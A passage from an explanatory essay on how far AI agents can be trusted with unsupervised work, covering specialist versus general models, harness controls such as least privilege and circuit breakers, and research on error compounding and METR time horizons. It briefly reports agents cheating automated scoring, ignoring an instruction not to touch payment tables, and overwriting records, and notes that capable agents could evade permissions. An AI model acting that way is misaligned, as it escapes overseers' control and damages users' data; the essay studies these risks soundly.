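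AI companies have since behaved much as the essay predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. Branwen allows that law and the fear of rare disasters could slow this down, and Aguirre's proposals on liability and computing power are meant to make that happen.

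However, the pressure is to remove the human, not necessarily to use a general model. One of Branwen's own examples is high-frequency trading, where the programs are both narrow and autonomous. The argument is a serious problem for Scientist AI and for tools that only give advice, but it gives the shop chain no reason to prefer a general agent to a domain-trained one that can also act.

Drexler thinks people can keep the most important decisions without losing much. Machines have the advantage of speed in short-term, tactical choices, but important strategic decisions usually leave time for a person to choose among options an AI has prepared. In the pipeline, the agent could retry a failed load at 2 a.m. but wait for the engineer to arrive before changing three weeks of financial records. The company would give up some unsupervised work, but that seems sensible for records that are hard to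 restore.

### Outside the domain

The oldest objection to specialist systems, familiar from the expert systems of the 1980s, is that they fail on problems outside their field, often without any sign of failure. Suppose a model trained to read dates has only seen files that put the month first, and a supplier starts writing 4 March as "04/03". The model will return 3 April, and because that is a valid date, a check for malformed dates won't catch the error.

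Aguirre acknowledges that even driving, a nominally narrow task, requires extensive knowledge of the world before a system can be reliable enough for safety-critical use. He suggests spending perhaps half of a computing budget on general training and the other half on a narrower range of tasks, so that near-human general intelligence supports the specialised skill. The result would be close to a general model with a great deal of fine-tuning, and much of the disagreement over training would then be about how to divide the budget between the two.

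Belcak and colleagues propose retraining the specialists periodically as the work changes, but this helps only after new cases have appeared. Until then, a specialist has to recognise an unfamiliar case and pass it to a broader model or a person, and a person may not be available overnight. If the specialist stops and waits, the engineer finds the pipeline still broken in the morning but the records intact, which is better for the finance team than a repair that erased their corrections.

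## The case that the surrounding system matters more than the model

An agent can overwrite finance's corrections only if somebody has given it permission to change them. If it can access only a copy of the database, it could waste a night but couldn't lose the records, whether the model is general-purpose or domain-trained. People who hold the third view argue from cases like this that trust should depend on what the agent can access, what checks its work and whether people can undo the result.

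In *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise*, Eisele (2026) reaches a similar position after an agent repaired a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. Seeing that the change worked was not enough to justify trusting the agent. Trust also depended on factors outside the model: how well Eisele knew the task, how much a mistake could break, how the machine could be recovered, and who else relied on it.

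### Control without approving every step

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give the general argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They describe two popular approaches to control as opposite extremes. One is to train the model well and leave safety decisions to it, and the other is to have a person approve every action. Approving everything gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor wins. Branwen saw the same pressure and concluded that tools would turn into agents. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that companies need controls that work without a person at every step, and that older branches of engineering already have plenty. Applied to the pipeline, some of them might look like this:

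- least privilege: the agent can write to the sales tables but not to the table that holds finance's corrections;
- a circuit breaker: the job stops if a repair would change more than, say, 5% of the stored totals;
- a fail-safe: if the agent crashes, reports go on showing the last totals that passed a check;
- reversible actions: each change creates a new version of the data and keeps the old one.

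These controls have gaps. Restoring an old version of a table only helps if somebody notices that the new version is wrong, and it doesn't recall an email already sent to the supplier.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply to people who cite Sutton's bitter lesson in favour of general models. They accept the lesson for AI methods but think it has never been close to true of products. For example, social media companies recommend posts with increasingly general models, but those models still need roughly a million lines of other code around them.

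Their optimism about control depends on a prediction that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. Bengio and Aguirre worry about the systems this prediction rules out. If the prediction is wrong, permissions and circuit breakers will protect less than they appear to, because a capable enough agent could find ways around them.

### What teams do in practice

The best evidence on how companies build agents is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the December study that The Decoder summarised. Its main results come from interviews with 20 teams and from the 86 survey responses, out of 306, that described systems in production or pilot use.

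Of the 60 respondents who gave a number of steps, 68% said their agent takes at most ten before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. The pipeline repair might take several hundred. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed-off test environment where its changes had to pass automated checks.

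Few teams trained their own weights. Fourteen of the 20 used off-the-shelf models without further training. Five fine-tuned on examples, though three of these teams did so only for some clients. One used models trained by reinforcement learning for scientific discovery. Teams complained that training takes a lot of work and that they have to repeat it for each new version of the underlying model.

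Reliability was the main obstacle. When asked for their top priority, 38% of practitioners chose "core technical performance", which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. The teams deployed unreliable agents by restricting what they could do. One agent that investigates outages could read the live systems but not change them, so it wrote bug reports for engineers. Another had the same access rights as the employee using it. Pan and colleagues conclude that practitioners get reliability more from system design than from advances in models.

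That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The survey records what teams chose, but it has no comparison group that used the same models with looser limits. It also leaves out teams that set strict limits and failed anyway. These practitioners did think the model mattered, since 17 of the 20 interviewed teams paid for leading closed models, and teams typically tested the most powerful ones they could get. The data date from April to November 2025, before the much stronger models of 2026, so some of these limits may have loosened since. Agents that a person checks every ten steps also provide little evidence about agents that work alone all night.

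### A general agent with specialist tools

Three of the interviewed teams paired a chemistry model with a general one. In this design, a general-purpose model plans the work and calls domain-trained models as tools, much as Belcak and colleagues suggested, though the specialist need not be a language model. This seems to offer the advantages of both, but the general model has to pick the right specialist, prepare its input, run it correctly and recognise when it would do better without it.

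Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues tested these skills on four scientific tasks in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). They gave an agent a workspace containing published specialist models, each with a short description, and left it to write its own code to run them. The specialist is far better than the general model in three of the tasks: estimating a galaxy's redshift (a measure related to its distance) from images, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that switch genes on), and predicting how RNA molecules fold. The fourth task is a set of 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy. Its specialist, AstroSage, is a small language model that newer general models have overtaken, so the agent should ignore it.

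To measure how well the agent used a specialist, the researchers calculated the share of the gap that it closed:

*G* = (*S* − *B*) / (*R* − *B*)

*B* is the general model's score when it answers alone, *R* is the specialist's score when the researchers ran it themselves, and *S* is the agent's score. *G* is 0 if access to the specialist didn't raise the agent's score above *B*, and 1 if the agent matched the specialist. The measure doesn't apply to the astronomy questions, where the specialist scores lower than the general model. The main experiment had 2,160 runs per task, on three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5. A perfect score on every task is 1.

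| Task | General model alone (*B*) | Specialist (*R*) | Agent, average (*S*) | Gap closed (*G*) | Runs finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy redshift | −2.701 | 0.753 | −0.109 | 0.750 | 76% |
| DNA promoters | −0.030 | 0.746 | 0.625 | 0.844 | 89% |
| RNA folding | 0.000 | 0.735 | 0.628 | 0.854 | 62% |
| Astronomy questions | 0.967 | 0.671 | 0.685 | – | 95% |

The formula can make results look better than they are. On the redshift task, an agent would score 0 by giving every galaxy the average redshift. The agents closed three quarters of the gap and still did slightly worse than that on average, because the general model's unaided guesses were so bad. The averages also leave out runs that hit the time limit, including more than a third of the RNA folding runs.

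The agents seem to have used whichever specialist matched the subject, whether or not it helped. On the three tasks where a specialist helps, they ran the right one in 95% to 99% of runs and almost never ran a wrong one. But on the astronomy questions, they used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs, and accuracy fell to about 69%, when the general model alone would have scored 97%. Some of the instructions pointed them towards AstroSage, but they used it in nearly all runs even when the instructions didn't mention it. Choosing by subject works only until general models outperform the specialist, so somebody has to keep comparing the two and remove specialists that are no longer better.

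The experiment's other main result was that the agent's score depended more on how much the researchers told it, from nothing extra to a full recipe for the task, than on the size of the model. On the redshift task, about nine in ten completed runs without extra information failed to clearly beat the trivial guess. With the recipe, every completed run matched the specialist. Asking the agent to check its own work hardly changed its behaviour, but giving it a tool that scored its drafts against the true answers raised the share of the gap closed by the mid-sized Qwen model from 82% to 92%. Even so, about 54% of the variation in score among serious attempts was between repeated runs of the same set-up.

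For the pipeline, these are arguments for writing good instructions and letting the agent test its totals against the till records. They are weaker evidence that the model matters less. All three models came from one family, and when Wiedmann and colleagues tried Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more than the information. The longest limit was 20 minutes. Written instructions also can't cover a fault that nobody has foreseen.

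### The invoice test

People who think companies overpay for AI capability often cite a test on supplier invoices, which Rui Yang Teo describes in the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026). Teo, then a master's student at MIT, and a co-author built a system of agents for a company that processes over $75 billion in these invoices a year. The agents investigate invoice errors, fix what they can and pass the rest to a person. The researchers tested four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices.

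The premium combination, which paired the strongest reasoning model with a premium model for reading documents, came last. It resolved 91% of the 44 invoices without human help, while a budget combination resolved 95% and a mid-priced one resolved all of them. Every failure was in detecting duplicates, where the agent had to weigh five competing rules at once. Teo thinks the strongest model deliberated too much and hedged on borderline matches that a more constrained model flagged.

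The premium combination missed four invoices, the budget one missed two and the mid-priced one missed none. If the premium and mid-priced combinations were equally good, and each of the four invoices on which they differed was a coin toss, one side would win all four by luck one time in eight. So the ranking could easily change with another 44 invoices. Teo acknowledges that the sample is small and adds that the errors were clearly defined, unlike the ambiguous cases that people find hardest. The percentages also don't distinguish between kinds of failure, though in unsupervised work an agent that hedges and hands an invoice to a clerk does much less harm than one that pays it twice.

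The test is better evidence that parts of a system affect one another. To save money, the researchers kept the premium reasoning model but gave it a cheaper document reader. Computation per invoice rose by about 68% because the agent had to clean up messier text first. They also compared a fixed sequence of agents with a design in which a supervisor could send work back. The supervisor made the system slower and more expensive, and both designs resolved exactly the same invoices. Teo concludes that success depended far more on the system than on the power of the model, but adding the supervisor didn't help either.

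### Measuring the harness against the model

Several research teams have estimated how much of an agent's success comes from the harness, with widely varying results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) includes some of the largest effects. On a small set of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in a harness built for software work and 34% in a general one, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. Switching harnesses changed each model's score by 34 percentage points, more than the 22-point difference between the two models in the same harness.

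*MedicalHarness* (2026), by contrast, found that the model mattered more than the harness. It tested 25 pairings of model and harness on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The model accounted for 58% of the variation in results, the harness for 12%, particular combinations of the two for another 12%, and chance differences between runs for the rest. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a similar analysis of coding tasks, attributed 2.7% of the variation to the model and 0.3% to the harness. The task itself mattered far more than either. The harness did affect the cost, and one model used twice as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per solved task in one harness as in another.

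Percentages like these depend heavily on what the researchers chose to compare. Including a weak model makes the choice of model look more important, and including a harness that doesn't suit the task does the same for the choice of harness. There is also no single best harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared six harnesses on three benchmarks and found that the best one for Claude, GPT and two other model families changed with the benchmark.

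More importantly, these experiments test whether a better harness helps an agent succeed, while the third view is mostly about how much damage an agent does when it fails. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, treats permissions and logging as outside constraints and doesn't study them. So even if the model explained nearly all of an agent's success, the case for backups and limited access would be just as strong. A company that accepted both points would choose the strongest model it could afford and still keep it away from the live records.

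### Harnesses that go out of date

Supporters of general models object that developers build harnesses around the weaknesses of current models, so the work becomes useless when those weaknesses disappear. Anthropic described a clear case in March 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, so engineers made the harness clear the context and start a fresh agent with notes from the last one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says these resets became "dead weight" with Claude Opus 4.5, which largely lacked the habit.

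The strongest evidence for the objection comes from *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), which tested agents on machine-learning tasks like those in public competitions, with the same hardware and 24 hours per task. Letting the model run code and see the results, instead of only writing code for another program to run, improved scores more than anything else tested. Once the model could do this, search strategies and teams of agents added no improvement distinguishable from chance. A single agent with a few basic tools matched or beat four elaborate published harnesses on every leading model. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate harnesses had a higher average, but the difference was within the margin of error.

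METR found something similar with older models in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Neither Anthropic's coding harness nor OpenAI's gave its model a significantly longer time horizon than METR's general harnesses did, although METR had not tuned those harnesses for any particular family of models.

But a complex harness doesn't always become less useful as models improve. Hu and colleagues found that it helped stronger models less on bug repairs, but that only the stronger models could make good use of it on more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program. The pipeline repair is probably more like the open-ended work. Anthropic's engineer also found that a separate checking agent became unnecessary for jobs a new model could do reliably alone, but still caught missing features in harder ones. The engineer expects harnesses to remain useful on harder tasks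 as models improve.

The usual reply to the objection is that it depends on what each part of the harness is for. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, tend to become unnecessary. Parts that provide structure, such as separate roles for separate agents, don't obviously depend on how strong the model is, though the experiments with teams of agents suggest that some of this structure may be unnecessary too. The reply is more convincing for backups, logs and permissions. The shop chain backs up its database even though its engineer is competent, and it would have the same reason to do so if a competent model took over.

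Better models may even call for tighter limits. Anthropic used to run the code that Claude wrote in the same environment as the passwords and access tokens for other systems. It later moved the tokens to where that code can't reach them. The obvious protection was to give each token narrow permissions, but this assumes the model can't do much with a limited token, which the company expected to become less true as models improved. Anthropic also keeps the log of each session outside the harness, so a new harness can resume the job after a crash.

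However, limits can also block necessary work, and no harness removes this drawback. An agent that can't change finance's corrections can't finish the repair, and if the company lifts that limit, it has to rely on the model's judgement.

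## Whether errors pile up as tasks get longer

The pipeline repair might take several hundred steps, so even an agent that rarely makes mistakes will probably make a few. Whether those mistakes matter depends on how often the agent recovers and whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

### The basic formula

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, no step affects the next, and a single error ruins the job, then its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is *p*^*n*. An agent that is 99% reliable on each step therefore has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly (0.99^100).

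The formula also gives the longest job the agent will finish with a given probability *s*. Setting *p*^*n* equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*. For an even chance of success, this is roughly 0.69 / (1 − *p*) when *p* is close to 1. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore do jobs about ten times as long.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 300 steps | Longest job with an even chance |
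|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 5% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 74% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 97% | 6,931 steps |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this reasoning. LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues use the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) to argue that progress is faster than it looks. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of short tasks, but it makes a 300-step job feasible.

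An agent can often recover from a single error. If it notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, its failure rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An agent that is 99% reliable and repairs nine errors in ten does as well as one that is 99.9% reliable and repairs none. But an agent usually needs outside evidence to notice its errors. Chen and colleagues report that, without such evidence, asking models to correct their own reasoning doesn't reliably improve it. The till records would let the agent check the totals, but not finance's manual corrections.

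### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's tests, which measure tasks by human time instead of steps. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Statisticians call this chance, for an agent that hasn't failed yet, the hazard. A constant hazard makes success decay like a radioactive substance:

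*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

*S*(*t*) is the chance of finishing a task of length *t*. The agent's 50% time horizon, *T*₅₀, acts as its half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

To find the horizon at another success rate *q*, set *S*(*t*) equal to *q* and solve for *t*:

*T*_*q* = *T*₅₀ × ln *q* / ln 0.5

This makes the 80% horizon 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. METR's 50% horizons were doubling about every seven months when Ord wrote, so the 99% horizon would reach any given length roughly four years after the 50% horizon did.

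The prediction was fairly close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data. Its 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15 minutes.

The half-life model's prediction was much further off for Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The corrected 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, so the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR's corrected analysis implies an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

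Some of this gap probably comes from METR's method. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by flattening, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR's analyst counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. Errors in the human completion times also lower the 80% horizon.

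Another likely cause is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If half the tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, the hazard is constant within every task. But across the whole set, the 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, whereas the half-life formula would predict an 80% horizon of 95 minutes. The hard tasks cause nearly all the early failures, and the easy ones keep the success rate up on long tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

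### Does the risk fall as the agent works?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026 after being persuaded by another researcher's analysis. That analysis used the Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve with an extra parameter, *k*, that describes how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard falls if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

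With this curve, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon becomes 0.322^(1/*k*). A *k* of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15, which puts the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 at about 1 hour 50 minutes, much closer to METR's figure.

If an agent that hasn't yet failed really is less likely to fail at each later step, it becomes more reliable as it works and is safer to leave alone after a good start. But if the risk only appears to fall because the data mix easy and hard tasks, a good start only suggests that the task was one of the easy ones.

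*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves are not enough to distinguish these explanations. When a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards would produce exactly the same curve, and so would some mixture of tasks with rising hazards.

Zhao gets around this by comparing repeated attempts at the same task. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds, for easy and hard tasks alike. If the hazard falls as the work goes on, the single task with the same chance of success is longer than two hours, because the second hour is safer than the first, and if the hazard rises, that task is shorter.

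Zhao found no model in METR's published data whose repeated attempts showed a falling hazard. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, the attempts suggested a rising hazard. Zhao also cites a separate analysis of the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. If the hazard were constant, that length would be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. On average, it was more than two fifths, which also suggests a rising hazard.

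This evidence is suggestive at best. It rests on the assumptions that attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and METR's data can't confirm either. In the newer release, the result for leading models disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. Even a real rise might not mean that earlier errors cause later ones, because difficulty may increase faster with task length for agents than for people. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

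Estimates are most uncertain at the success rates that matter most for unsupervised work. For Opus 4.6, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while METR's curve, extended that far, gives about 20 seconds. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain", and neither number seems reliable enough for deciding what to leave running overnight.

### Models that see their own mistakes

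Sinha and colleagues built a task that they could make as long as they liked. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any error is a failure to carry out simple instructions.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it had to answer immediately. Larger models completed more turns before making an error, although the small ones already had all the knowledge the task required. The models had almost no trouble looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers as separate tasks, but they struggled to keep track of the total while doing both.

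Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant *p*. The cause could have been the length of the conversation or the wrong answers building up in it. To find out which, the researchers rewrote the history with a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect. The models did worse as the researchers inserted more errors, and greater size didn't prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that models learn in training to continue a text as it has been going, so a text full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

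But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning taught them to aim for the right answer, or because the set-up removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. Showing other models only the most recent turns also helped. Telling models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, partly because they sometimes made errors while checking.

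Reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. When the researchers supplied many words at once and required the correct sum at least 80% of the time, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Agents built on newer models are probably less prone to self-conditioning than the 2025 headline result suggests, since most of them reason before acting.

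It is harder to tell how much self-conditioning affects real work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed attempts on three more realistic agent tests and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, looked like self-conditioning. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. In one such failure, an agent shopping online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may repeat a bad search because it has no better idea, rather than because it has seen itself fail.

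### Longer versions of more realistic tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in four more realistic settings: websites, computer operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Their test suite, HORIZON, either inserts steps the agent can't skip or joins several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 attempts by agents using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

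As tasks got longer, success tended to hold steady or decline gradually at first and then drop sharply. The drop came after very little lengthening on the websites and much later in the operating systems and databases. The simple formula *p*^*n* instead predicts that success loses the most percentage points at the start and then levels off. The observed pattern suggests that later steps are harder than earlier ones. However, some of the inserted steps may have been harder wherever they appeared, and combining tasks adds the work of switching between them.

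To find out why the agents failed, Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into seven categories. Its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 40. Planning errors and lost information accounted for much of the failure. In one of their database examples, which could have happened in the pipeline, an agent builds an early table without filtering out deleted records, and every later calculation uses that table and comes out too high. In another, a user tells the agent never to touch the payments tables, and much later the agent proposes deleting one of their indexes. The instruction was still in its context, but the agent was no longer taking it into account.

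Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone probably won't fix the drop in success on longer tasks. They plotted success against length for only two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, so the length at which success collapses has probably changed since. Their error categories describe what went wrong but don't show that length caused it, since an agent can also make a planning error on a short task.

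### What length adds

In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate the effect of length from the ordinary compounding of errors. An evaluator divides a long task into stages and tests the agent on each one from a clean starting point. Multiplying the success rates predicts how often the agent should complete the whole task. For example, an agent that succeeds on each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something about doing them in sequence is making the work harder.

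The gap is measured as the natural logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the actual rate, which is about 1.4 in this example. A result near zero means compounding explains the whole decline. The result can be negative, because an agent working through the whole task may learn from feedback or repair an earlier mistake.

Peng and colleagues cite two software tests that come close to such a measurement, though they don't report one of their own. One of them, ChainSWE, has 100 chains of related bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they began each one with a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Ordinary compounding can't explain this drop, because the scores are averages per bug. If the fixes were independent, a longer chain would make a perfect run less likely without changing the average. Nearly half the later failures were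 on bugs that the same systems could fix when they started from correct code.

The other test, SWE-Milestone, shows an even larger difference. Agents scored about 80% or more on stages of a software project when they started each stage from a clean copy, but the best score was 38% when they worked continuously on one copy. Peng and colleagues warn that nobody has combined the separate scores into a proper prediction for the whole project, so some of this drop could be ordinary compounding.

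These results suggest that mistakes left in an agent's work matter, as do those in its conversation. A fresh context would help with the mistakes in the conversation, but the agent would still inherit the damaged code or, in the pipeline, the damaged tables. The shop chain could limit this damage by testing each repair before starting the next and restoring the last good copy if a test fails.

### A million steps without an error

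Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far this kind of correction can go under ideal conditions. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models never succeeded with more than five or six disks.

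Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and nothing else from the history. The system keeps asking for answers until one has three more votes than any other. If at worst all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

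where *k* is the required lead. With *p* at 99.9%, a single answer per move would leave essentially no chance of a perfect run. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise it to about 35%, and a lead of three to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain affordable.

The system completed the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small general-purpose model that doesn't reason before answering. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per step but would have cost more overall.

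Voting among several answers works only if they aren't all wrong at once. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two answers were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict. Unusually long or badly formatted answers were signs of faulty reasoning, so the team discarded them. This reduced the problem, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where taking the majority answer improved a mid-sized model's results only slightly. This is probably because the votes were all based on the same conversation, which might already contain mistakes, while each call in MAKER was given only the current position.

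The puzzle is also unusually well suited to this method. A short prompt can describe its entire state, each move has one correct answer, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested whether a system could carry out instructions, not whether it could work out what to do. Voting would probably work just as well for deciding how to convert a date, but it would fail for deciding which of finance's corrections to keep if the model misunderstood why finance made them, because most of the votes would then be wrong in the same way.

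### Which kind of model this counts against

The formula uses only a success rate and a number of steps, so it applies in the same way to a domain-trained model working through 300 steps as to a general one. The experiments don't show that general models are worse in this respect, because they didn't compare them with domain-trained models on the same long task. Sinha and colleagues say that fine-tuning for a task might change their results.

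Small differences in reliability matter a great deal when errors compound, and this can favour either kind of model. Suppose, for illustration, that a general model gets each of 300 steps right 99.5% of the time. It then has a 22% chance of completing the job. A specialist that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance. But if three of the steps fall outside the specialist's training and it has only a 50% chance on each, its chance of completing the job falls to about 9%. It would need to get those three steps right about 67% of the time to match the general model.

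Domain training is most valuable for long jobs made of familiar steps, and its advantage can disappear after a few unfamiliar ones. Model size may also matter. Larger models stayed accurate for longer in Sinha and colleagues' task, where one model had to keep the running total. In MAKER, where each call handled a single move, a small model was enough. That supports Belcak and colleagues' case for using small models on routine steps, provided something else can divide the work correctly.

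## How long a task general agents can finish in tests, and how often

The per-step success rates in those examples were illustrative, because nobody has measured how often an agent gets each step of a real repair right. Researchers have measured success on whole tasks, mostly with general-purpose models. METR's latest results suggest that the best of these models succeed roughly half the time on tasks that take a person about a working week. The pipeline repair is shorter than that, but whether this is reassuring depends on how METR calculates the figure and what happens when the models fail.

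### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people doing the tasks. It hires contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the average. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR usually uses an expert's estimate.

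Next, METR's staff choose a harness for the agent and fix any obvious problems on a small set of practice tasks, then run the agent six times on each task in a separate test set. Every attempt either passes or fails. Reviewers check for attempts in which the agent cheated the scoring, and rescore them if necessary.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which predicts the chance of success on a task of length *t*:

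*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task in a large family of similar tasks counts for less, so that one family can't dominate the result.

Setting *P* to 80% and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's original horizons for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply that *β* is about 0.8. With that value, the curve predicts that GPT-5 will complete an eight-hour task about 26% of the time and fail a five-minute task about 6% of the time.

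The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent's chance of finishing any one of them may be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for unsupervised work than a 50% chance on every task, but only if the agent's owner can tell in advance which kind of task they are giving it. METR identified the kinds by running each task several times, which the shop chain can't do with its live database.

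### What a horizon leaves out

METR's time horizons apply only to the kinds of task it tested, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting levels. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model with a one-week horizon in one field might have a horizon of an hour or less in another.

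METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project, so a repair that takes the pipeline's own engineer two days might count as a week's work. General agents currently have at least an even chance of finishing tasks up to about that length.

Critics often say that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work, and METR agrees. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when researchers judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. A METR version of the pipeline repair would have to specify which of finance's corrections to keep, whereas in the real job the agent is told only to get the totals right and has to work out what finance wanted. This difference may be one reason the horizons Naam took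 from company records are so much shorter.

### From minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and retested several models. The table shows some of the results and the later figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
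| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
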